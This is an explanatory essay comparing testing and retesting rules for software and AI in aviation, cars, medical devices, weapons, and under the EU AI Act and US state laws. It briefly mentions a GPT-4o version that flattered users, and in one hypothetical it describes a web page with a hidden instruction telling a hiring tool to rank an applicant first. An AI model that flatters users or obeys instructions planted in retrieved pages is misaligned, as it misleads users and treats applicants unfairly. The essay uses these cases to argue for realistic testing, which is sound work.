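Companies that write software for aircraft usually follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way to meet its airworthiness regulations. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), this route is optional, but a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has almost the same policy. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows an alternative method if it is equally safe and EASA approves it.

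The aviation software standard DO-178C has three levels of testing. Low-level tests check small pieces of code, and software integration tests check how the pieces work together. Hardware/software integration tests check the program on the target computer, the kind that will run it in the aircraft. According to a bilingual copy of the standard, *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, the preferred test uses the target computer in conditions that closely resemble its real ones. Engineers should run at least some tests this way because some errors appear only under those conditions.

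Developers can also get certification credit for tests on a simulator or on an emulator, which imitates the target computer. If the code they test differs from the code that will run on the aircraft, they should list and justify the differences. DO-178C also recognises that some tests are better done outside the finished system because they need finer control over the inputs than a complete system allows. For example, it may be hard to make a real sensor report an impossible altitude at a chosen moment, but easy to feed that value to a single function.

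According to the standard, low-level tests may be less effective than the high-level tests they replace, because they exercise less of the whole system. Testing a chatbot's safety filter on stored answers has the same weakness.

How far a simulator can replace the real computer is debatable. When EASA consulted on draft guidance, the British company QinetiQ pointed out an apparent contradiction. One passage ruled out using simulation to show that software was compatible with the target computer, but another allowed a company to analyse the differences between the simulated and target environments and give a rationale.

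When a company modifies approved software, both agencies ask for a change impact analysis to determine what the company must verify again. If the company puts unchanged software to a new use, the original approval can stand if it was at a high enough level for that use and the software has a good service record. Aviation rules therefore don't require a full retest after every change, but the company has to show why a partial one is enough.

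In its comparison of DO-178C with the previous edition, the FAA notes that developers who move software to a new processor should expect to rerun at least a minimal set of hardware/software integration tests. Anthropic's compiler fault in 2025 supports such a rule, because the same code worked on ordinary processors and failed on TPUs.

DO-178C also covers "parameter data items", data that affect how a program behaves without being part of its code. The developer has to give them a software level based on how serious a failure would be, and plan how to verify and modify them. CrowdStrike's rule files would have received more scrutiny under this approach, and so would a chatbot's system prompt.

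The FAA also wants companies to protect software against partial loading and to make its part number verifiable once it is on the aircraft. A verifiable part number is a simple version of the configuration record described earlier, applied to the installed copy instead of the one in the developer's files.

### Boeing's Starliner flight in 2019

Testing the right software on the right computer may still miss an error if the test stops too early. In December 2019, Boeing launched an uncrewed Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station. After separating from its Atlas V rocket, the capsule failed to fire its thrusters to reach the correct orbit. SpaceNews reported that its mission clock was 11 hours off. Boeing had to cancel the docking, and the capsule returned after two days.

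NASA explained that Starliner had read the time from the rocket during the countdown, before the rocket set the correct value. After separation, the software therefore acted as if the capsule were at a different point in the mission.

Boeing had tested the capsule and rocket together by sending electronics loaded with the flight software to the rocket's operator, United Launch Alliance, but the simulation ended when the two vehicles separated. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said in Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week* that engineers would have seen the problem if they had continued until the first orbital burn. A simulation from launch to docking takes more than a day, so the team had decided to test the mission in "chunks". If each chunk started with a correct clock, engineers could not see how an error in one phase would affect the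 next.

The missed burn prompted engineers to check the rest of the software while the capsule was in orbit, and they found another error. Before re-entry, the crew module separates from the service module, which contains many of the thrusters. The thruster controller needed one map of the valves while the modules were attached and another after separation, but it had only the first. With the wrong map, the service module could have hit and damaged the crew module. Boeing sent corrected software to the capsule about three hours before landing.

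The controller had not been available for the software test because another team was using it to test-fire the engines. Engineers used an emulator, which did not reveal the missing map. The documents that defined the controller's connections also omitted the second map, so engineers who based tests on them had no reason to check for it. A longer simulation would have caught the clock error but might well have missed the mapping error if engineers had used the same emulator.

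NASA and Boeing eventually agreed on 80 recommendations, according to NASA. One was to run an end-to-end test before each flight with as much of the flight hardware as possible (ClickOrlando, *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight*, 2020). Boeing also promised to specify the exact hardware each laboratory test required. This resembles the list of versions and settings suggested earlier for outside tests of AI models.

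A laboratory test of this kind would probably not have revealed Starliner's other main problem, which was interruptions to its radio link with the ground. The link was interrupted 37 times, all but once over northern Europe and Russia, and NASA later attributed the trouble to radio interference. Boeing discovered the problem when the spacecraft flew over that region, so the flight served as a live trial of the whole system with no astronauts at risk.

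### Learned models in aircraft

EASA has adapted its approach to machine learning by distinguishing the trained model from the one installed on the aircraft. Engineers typically train a neural network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one. The conversion may involve storing the model's numbers in fewer bits and using a different compiler. EASA calls the converted version the inference model.

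Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through increasingly complete tests. A report on EASA's (2021) project with the Swiss company Daedalean turns the V into a W. In the W, engineers train the model and verify the learning process, then implement the model on its intended platform, verify it again and integrate it with the rest of the system. Finally, they check the system against its requirements.

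Suppose a network recognises 99% of runways after training but only 96% after conversion. Testing only the trained model would miss the drop, while testing only the installed model would give the 96% score without showing whether training or conversion caused the errors. Testing both versions shows that conversion lowered the score. Some chatbots also refused fewer requests after quantization, which is another reason to test both versions.

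Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on "Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications" is guidance, not a regulation. EASA defines Level 1 applications as those that enhance human capabilities and Level 2 applications as those that work with people as a team. The paper mainly concerns models that developers freeze before installation, so it is less useful for a product that searches the web or receives a new prompt every week.

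Industry has taken longer to agree on a standard. In 2019, SAE International, a US standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI. It is writing guidelines, designated ED-324/ARP6983, for developing aircraft systems with machine learning. EUROCAE at one point aimed to publish them by the end of 2025. It opened a draft for comments in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and slides from the two organisations give a later target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 among the standards under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

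### Cars and software updates

The main standard on faults in road vehicles' electronic systems is ISO 26262, which is voluntary. Its 2018 edition requires evidence that embedded software meets its safety requirements in the target environment. A manufacturer can test the software on a real control unit connected to a simulated car, on a network of control units or in a complete vehicle. The required rigour rises with the risk, so brake software would normally get more thorough tests than software for the interior lights.

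Engineers can test small units of code outside the target environment, for example on an office computer. They then have to analyse how the two environments differ and use the analysis to plan further tests in the target environment. This is a stronger safeguard than a written justification, because each identified difference leads to another test. After a change, the manufacturer analyses its impact and decides which earlier steps to repeat.

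ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds advice on AI in road vehicles. It is a voluntary "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers the quality of training data as well as testing, and expects manufacturers to keep checking their safety case while the cars are in use. These continued checks matter because a system that recognises pedestrians can fail on an unfamiliar kind of electric scooter even though no component has broken and no code has changed.

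UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates. They must record which software versions belong to each approved vehicle system, together with data for checking that nobody has altered the software. The regulation is binding in countries that apply it. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, while the United States doesn't use the UN's vehicle regulations.

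Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check that it is compatible with the last known hardware and software of the cars that will receive it. Two cars of the same model may differ after several years of repairs and optional updates, much as two hosts of the same AI model may use different chat templates. The manufacturer must also assess whether the update affects any system that the authorities have approved, in which case it may need a new or extended approval. If an over-the-air installation fails, the car must return to its previous software version or go into a safe state.

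Regulation 156 mostly governs the software update process, so it does not specify how many pedestrians a camera must recognise after an update. Other vehicle regulations set some performance requirements, and the manufacturer's own engineers choose many of the tests. Manufacturers following Regulation 156 would more reliably catch an update sent to the wrong cars than one that made a learned model slightly worse.

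### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

US law has long required medical device manufacturers to test more than a prototype. Under the old quality regulation, they had to validate a device's design on initial production units, lots or batches, "or their equivalents". Validation means showing that the device meets its users' needs as well as its written specifications.

New quality rules from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took effect in February 2026. They incorporate ISO 13485, an otherwise voluntary international standard, which makes it binding in the United States. The standard requires manufacturers to carry out validation on representative products, such as initial production units or their equivalents, and to record why they chose those products. If a device is meant to connect to other devices, manufacturers must also validate it while it is connected.

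Whether something is an equivalent depends on what the test is for. An infusion pump with an early version of the motor may be good enough for testing whether nurses understand the screen, but not for testing whether the pump delivers the right dose. A manufacturer that validates an AI model on a large server and then sells it on a tablet would likewise have to explain why the change of hardware doesn't matter.

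A medical device manufacturer usually has to review, verify and, where appropriate, validate a design change before introducing it. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally also needs new permission from the FDA. This can be slow for products that developers want to retrain regularly, so in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes certain future changes.

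The FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI, first published in December 2024, recommends that a company describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding, but a company can skip a new application only if the change stays within the plan that the FDA authorised.

In February 2020, before Congress passed the law, the FDA accepted one such plan for later changes to an algorithm. The plan was part of the company's application for Caption Guidance, software that shows people how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In one of the studies behind the FDA's decision to authorise the software, eight nurses who were not ultrasound experts used it, and five cardiologists judged the images.

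The FDA's rule for this category of device requires a protocol for future changes to identify the level of change to the specifications or intended use that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the risks of such a change. The protocol must also set the measures, pass marks and methods of analysis for testing the changes it covers.

Suppose the company retrains the software on additional ultrasound images, a change that the plan allows. The company then runs the agreed tests on the new version. If the results meet the pass marks, it can release the version without returning to the FDA; otherwise, it can't release it under the plan. A version that also diagnosed heart disease would have a different purpose, so the company would need to apply again.

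The main advantage is that the company and the regulator agree on the test before anyone has a result to defend. The protocol could require a silent trial in hospitals before release. The European Union's AI Act similarly allows for changes a provider has planned in advance.

A plan can only cover changes and harms that somebody has foreseen. If OpenAI had based one for GPT-4o on its usual tests in early 2025, the version that flattered users could have passed. Such plans therefore suit a device with one narrow task better than a chatbot that people use for almost anything.

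### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, has a stricter rule for when retesting is required. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It binds the department's staff and programmes, but it is not a law passed by Congress.

The directive requires thorough checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests of the whole system. These should show that the weapon works as intended in real operations, including against an opponent who adapts. After the initial operational tests, any further change requires new verification and testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features.

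Engineers do not have to repeat every field exercise after an update. They begin with a regression test of the software, automated where feasible, which also looks for new operating states and new ways of moving between them. For example, a drone might have states for searching, tracking a target and returning to base. If an update lets it resume an attack after losing contact with its operator, that is a new state and needs further tests. Changes in how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

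The US Congressional Research Service explains that the retesting requirement also applies when machine learning changes how a system operates. A weapon that kept learning in the field would therefore need testing again after each such change, which is a strong practical reason to freeze the model before deployment.

The focus on operating states fits a learned model less well. A drone with a retrained model could have the same states but be more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank while tracking. A regression test that only compared the lists of states would miss this, so testers would also need to run both versions on many images and compare which targets they chose.

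### Whether the rules prevent failures

Commercial aviation has an excellent safety record, but it is hard to tell how much its software standards contribute. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" should mean. Airlines also have trained pilots, backup systems and independent accident investigators, and no comparable group of airlines flies without the standards.

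The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show that certified software can still be part of an unsafe system. A flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave it wrong data. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests had not simulated the sensor failure, so the test pilots did not face the many other alarms that came with it and made the real emergency much harder.

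There is better evidence that changes are dangerous. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports the agency's analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, which attributed 242 of them to software failures. Of those, 192 (79%) were caused by defects introduced in changes made after the device was first produced and distributed. The figures are old, and they don't show what share of all changes caused trouble. But they are a good reason to test updates rather than rely on the original approval alone.

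Some of the assumptions behind these rules are hard to apply to learned models. DO-178C bases tests on requirements and notes that engineers can't fully test a program's response to abnormal inputs unless the requirements specify the correct response. Nobody can write a complete list of correct answers for a general chatbot. A developer can specify that the chatbot should not help with poisoning, but people will disagree about how it should answer some questions about pesticides.

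Code coverage, which engineers often use to measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, is also a poor guide. In a simple neural network, every input goes through the same multiplications, so a single picture may run every line. Engineers would then have 100% coverage but would have learned almost nothing about how the network handles the next picture.

Change impact analysis is also less reliable for AI models. An engineer who changes the brightness of a cockpit display can usually show that the change won't affect the fuel pump. It is much harder to show that further training changes a model's behaviour only on the intended subject.

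EUROCAE's working group gives another reason for caution, describing AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic", though the identical replies in Thinking Machines' experiment showed that this is not true of every system. Repeatability makes a test easier to check, but even a perfectly repeatable model can fail on an input that nobody tried.

The older rules fit the conventional software around an AI model much better than they fit the model itself. An AI company could adopt aviation's check of the installed version, or the UN's check of the vehicle receiving the update, without first working out how to specify a good answer. The table compares how the main rules treat testing and changes.

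| Rule and its force | What must be tested | How close to the product | What triggers a retest | Accepted substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, accepted means of meeting binding aircraft rules | Software against its requirements | Some tests on the target computer | Changes that could affect verified functions, including a new processor | Emulators, simulators and justified differences |
| EASA's machine-learning paper, guidance | The trained model and the installed model | The second check covers the model as implemented for its platform | Retraining or a new conversion | Another method that EASA accepts |
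| ISO 26262, voluntary | Embedded software against its safety requirements | A control unit, a network of units or a whole vehicle | Changes, according to an impact analysis | Unit tests elsewhere, with further tests on the target |
| UN Regulation 156, binding where applied | The update process and compatibility with each vehicle | Last known hardware and software of the receiving cars | Updates that affect approved systems | A recorded assessment that approved systems are unaffected |
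| US medical device rules, binding | Whether the device meets users' needs | Initial production units or their equivalents | Design changes, as appropriate | Representative products; an authorised change plan can replace a new application |
| Directive 3000.09, binding within the US Department of Defense | Hardware, software and the whole weapon | Realistic operating conditions | Any change after initial operational tests | Software regression tests first, with wider tests for new operating states |

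## Testing rules for high-risk and general-purpose AI

The European Union and some US states now have rules written specifically for AI. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 expressly requires a company to test the exact configuration it deploys. Both use broader concepts, such as a system's intended purpose or whether a modification is substantial, and the company is usually the first to decide how these apply to its product.

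Suppose a company sells a tool for ranking job applicants. An update keeps the model's weights but lets the tool search the web for applicants' past work. It also adds a filter meant to remove any mention of health or religion from the tool's summaries. The search might return details about another person with the same name, or a page where an applicant has hidden an instruction to rank her first. The filter might miss a reference to religion that the model took from a newspaper article. A test of the model alone, run before the update, would not reveal any of these problems.

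### Tests of high-risk systems before release

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The hiring tool would be high-risk because it ranks applicants. A general chatbot normally would not be, unless someone gave it a high-risk purpose.

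*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, requires the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) to test a high-risk system before release to ensure that it will "perform consistently" for its "intended purpose". The provider must also choose its measures and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand. For example, the company might decide that no more than 1 in 1,000 summaries may describe the wrong person. The Act doesn't set that limit or the number of summaries to check. By the earlier formula for rare harms, the company would need about 3,000 summaries without a mistake.

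*Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that advertises web search would therefore find it hard to justify testing the tool only with search switched off. The same article describes testing data as a way to confirm the expected performance of "that system" before release, which suggests that the tested and released systems should be the same.

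But neither article mentions the system prompt, the make of chip or the number format. A company could argue that a version with a slightly different prompt is still the same system. Regulators have not had to settle that argument, because the high-risk requirements don't apply yet.

The Act is more specific about records. Annex IV requires technical documentation that identifies the versions of the system and relevant software, describes the hardware the system should run on, and includes signed and dated test reports. This is close to the configuration record described earlier, and an inspector could compare it with the running product. The annex doesn't explicitly require the system prompt or a hash of each file, so two different configurations could match the same documents.

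Most providers will carry out their own *conformity assessment*, the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. Under Article 43, for example, the provider of a hiring tool does this internally. Biometric systems need an outside assessor if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards.

Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies these requirements from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

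If the company adds web search to its existing hiring tool in November 2027, the tool can therefore remain outside the rules, but the same change in January 2028 may bring it under them. Some companies may hurry to release risky features before the deadline.

### When an update requires a new assessment

After release, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment if it makes a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider had not "foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. The hiring tool still ranks applicants when it has web search, so its purpose is the same. Whether the provider must repeat the assessment therefore depends on whether the search affects compliance, for example with the requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity.

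A provider may have to test an updated model to find out whether the law requires testing. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, sets a lower threshold than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the recital, moving a model to different serving software could require a new assessment, but under the definition, the provider could carry on if it compared the old and new outputs and found no relevant difference. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so relying on the definition is probably safer for a provider that has made the comparison than for one that has assumed the result.

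In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, Schnurr (2026) describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to count as a substantial modification.

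Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Schnurr doesn't settle these cases, but points out that lowering the shortlist score could alter the system's risks without any change to its code or training data.

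Schnurr wants the Commission to publish a list of the kinds of change that may affect compliance. His own list includes new external tools, system prompts that unlock new abilities, and reconfigured filters, so it covers both parts of the hiring tool's update. He also recommends learning from draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, where the question is whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product or makes known risks more likely. Adding web search would create a new way to attack the hiring tool, because anyone who can publish a web page could try to influence the tool.

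Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that included Schnurr's paper, which is a reason for some caution about his warnings against burdensome rules. His examples are still useful whichever threshold the Commission chooses.

A new assessment may not require repeating every test. Schnurr cites the EU's "Blue Guide" to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests of aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This principle is easier to apply to a machine with separate parts than to a language model. Web results become part of the text the model reads, so they could change how it judges the rest of an application. The company would have good reason to check the search and also repeat its tests for bias in the rankings.

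The Act's focus on one system at a time creates another gap. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm when a patient's condition worsens on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, under a plan it has already declared, and the system becomes more accurate. But a given risk score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and only testing the systems together would reveal the problem.

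Providers can avoid some new assessments by planning ahead, much as American medical device companies can with the FDA's change control plans. The hiring company could describe web search in its initial assessment and limit how much the search may affect accuracy. Article 43 expressly exempts planned changes in systems that continue to learn after release, and Article 3's definition of "substantial modification" excludes planned changes more generally. Providers therefore have an incentive to describe future updates broadly. A provider that mentioned only "additional data sources" would give regulators very little information about the risks of searching the open web, and they would have good reason to reject that description as a plan.

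### Trials with real users

Article 9 allows but does not require providers to include real-world trials in their testing. Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system on real people before release under conditions that include an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. Such a trial doesn't count as putting the system on the market. The Omnibus extended this option to products such as medical devices, and a new Article 60a lets national governments permit similar trials of products such as cars and aircraft.

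The rules are less clear for chatbots. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that developers routinely run A/B tests in existing products, give selected customers private previews, and put unreleased models on public comparison sites such as LMArena. He finds no equivalent of Article 60 for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk.

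If regulators treated every A/B test as a full release, developers might rely more on offline tests, which are usually less realistic. If they counted any live trial as testing, a company could give an update to a million people and claim not to have released it. Limiting the number of users and the length of a trial would solve much of this problem.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

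The AI Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Under Article 55, their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The duties apply to the model, so Article 55 alone doesn't require a developer to test each product that contains it.

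The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that it is relevant only for providers of these models "and not AI systems", but it also recognises that the surrounding software and the computing power available in use can alter a model's effects. It therefore expects developers to test the model with tools and scaffolding similar to those it will have in its expected use. For example, if a developer planned to connect a model to a search engine, testing it without web search would be a poor match for that use.

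The Code also calls for worst-case tests. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators assess their models, and must give those evaluators access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025).

Developers can do less, and may be able to skip outside evaluators, if a new model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the full process. To qualify, the new model should score no higher than the old one on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and should have no known difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. The Code sets no numerical limit for a negligible difference, so two developers could treat the same gap differently. A benchmark run without tools could also make two models look equally capable when one is much better at using the web.

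Each developer also has to give regulators a report that explains why its model's risks are acceptable, and update it if that explanation no longer holds. The Code mentions access to additional tools as one possible reason for an update. A developer that makes such a change deliberately should finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to users. Of the European rules, this one applies most directly to a chatbot that gains web access. Still, the change must be material, and a developer that had already tested the model with a similar search tool could reasonably conclude that its report was still valid.

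A general chatbot can also become high-risk without any technical change. If a company builds a recruiting service on it, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. It is less clear what happens when an HR employee only asks the chatbot to summarise a few CVs. Schnurr fears that a low threshold would turn many ordinary chatbot users into regulated providers.

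Agents complicate this further because an agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job candidates even if nobody set it up to do so. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, which may still change, extend the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that the model contributes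 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 doesn't specify which tests developers must run. It also leaves large developers to define, in a published safety framework, when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. One developer could count only further training, so adding web search to the same weights would not require a report. Another could also count any new tool that lets the model act on outside systems. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a promise in the framework to retest after certain changes is legally binding.

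New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers that must comply with both laws may in practice publish a report whenever a change meets the stricter of their own definitions of a substantial modification.

### Technical guidance and developers' own frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary document, comes closest to requiring realistic tests. It calls for organisations to demonstrate a system's performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and to document their test sets, measures and tools. For the hiring tool, similar conditions would presumably include live search results and the new filter, although a simulated search engine could also count as "similar". ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI,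 calls for organisations to define and document how they check their systems, but leaves the choice of tests to them.

Developers' own frameworks often set more specific triggers for testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys existing ones. It covers a major new feature if the earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. For example, adding web access could make the capabilities report out of date, as a new filter could for the safeguards report. OpenAI decides whether the reports still apply, and it was revising the framework in August 2026.

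Other companies have linked new tests more closely to training. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy used a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Both companies have since replaced these versions.

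Such triggers are easy to measure and suit a model that becomes more capable through training, but they would probably have missed the web-search update. Connecting a search engine uses no training compute, and a single new tool is unlikely to amount to six months of progress. Yet search could immediately give the model up-to-date instructions for an attack or expose it to hostile text.

### The same update under each rule

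The table shows how these rules apply to an update that adds web access and a new filter but leaves the weights unchanged. The first row covers the hiring tool. In the other rows, the developer of a frontier model adds the same features to a general chatbot.

| Rule | Does the update require a new test? | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 for hiring) | Probably, through a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned the change or can show that compliance is unaffected | The provider |
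| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Yes, if the new tools materially change the risks and earlier tests did not cover them | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | No specific test; a new report if the change makes the model "substantially modified" | The developer, under its published framework |
| NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Not by law; NIST's wording supports a test with web access and the filter | The organisation |
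| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Yes, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply | OpenAI |

European regulators will be able to challenge some of these decisions. The Omnibus makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order a company to give it access to a system and to keep relevant data, so it could compare what a developer reported about a model with how the finished chatbot behaves. It would be responsible for the hiring tool only if the company had also developed the model. Otherwise, a national authority would normally be responsible.

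A customer that updates an AI system may become responsible for testing it. Suppose an employer buys the hiring tool and connects it to a search engine. If this is a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider and has to carry out the new conformity assessment. But the employer may know nothing about the model's weaknesses or how the original provider tested it. The Omnibus therefore requires the original provider to share its technical documentation and known failure modes where the new provider needs them, and to give the new provider targeted access for testing.

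The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model, tools or other components, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. These duties should make it easier to test the full system when several companies control its parts. However, the maker of a general chatbot can avoid the duty to cooperate with a new provider by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.
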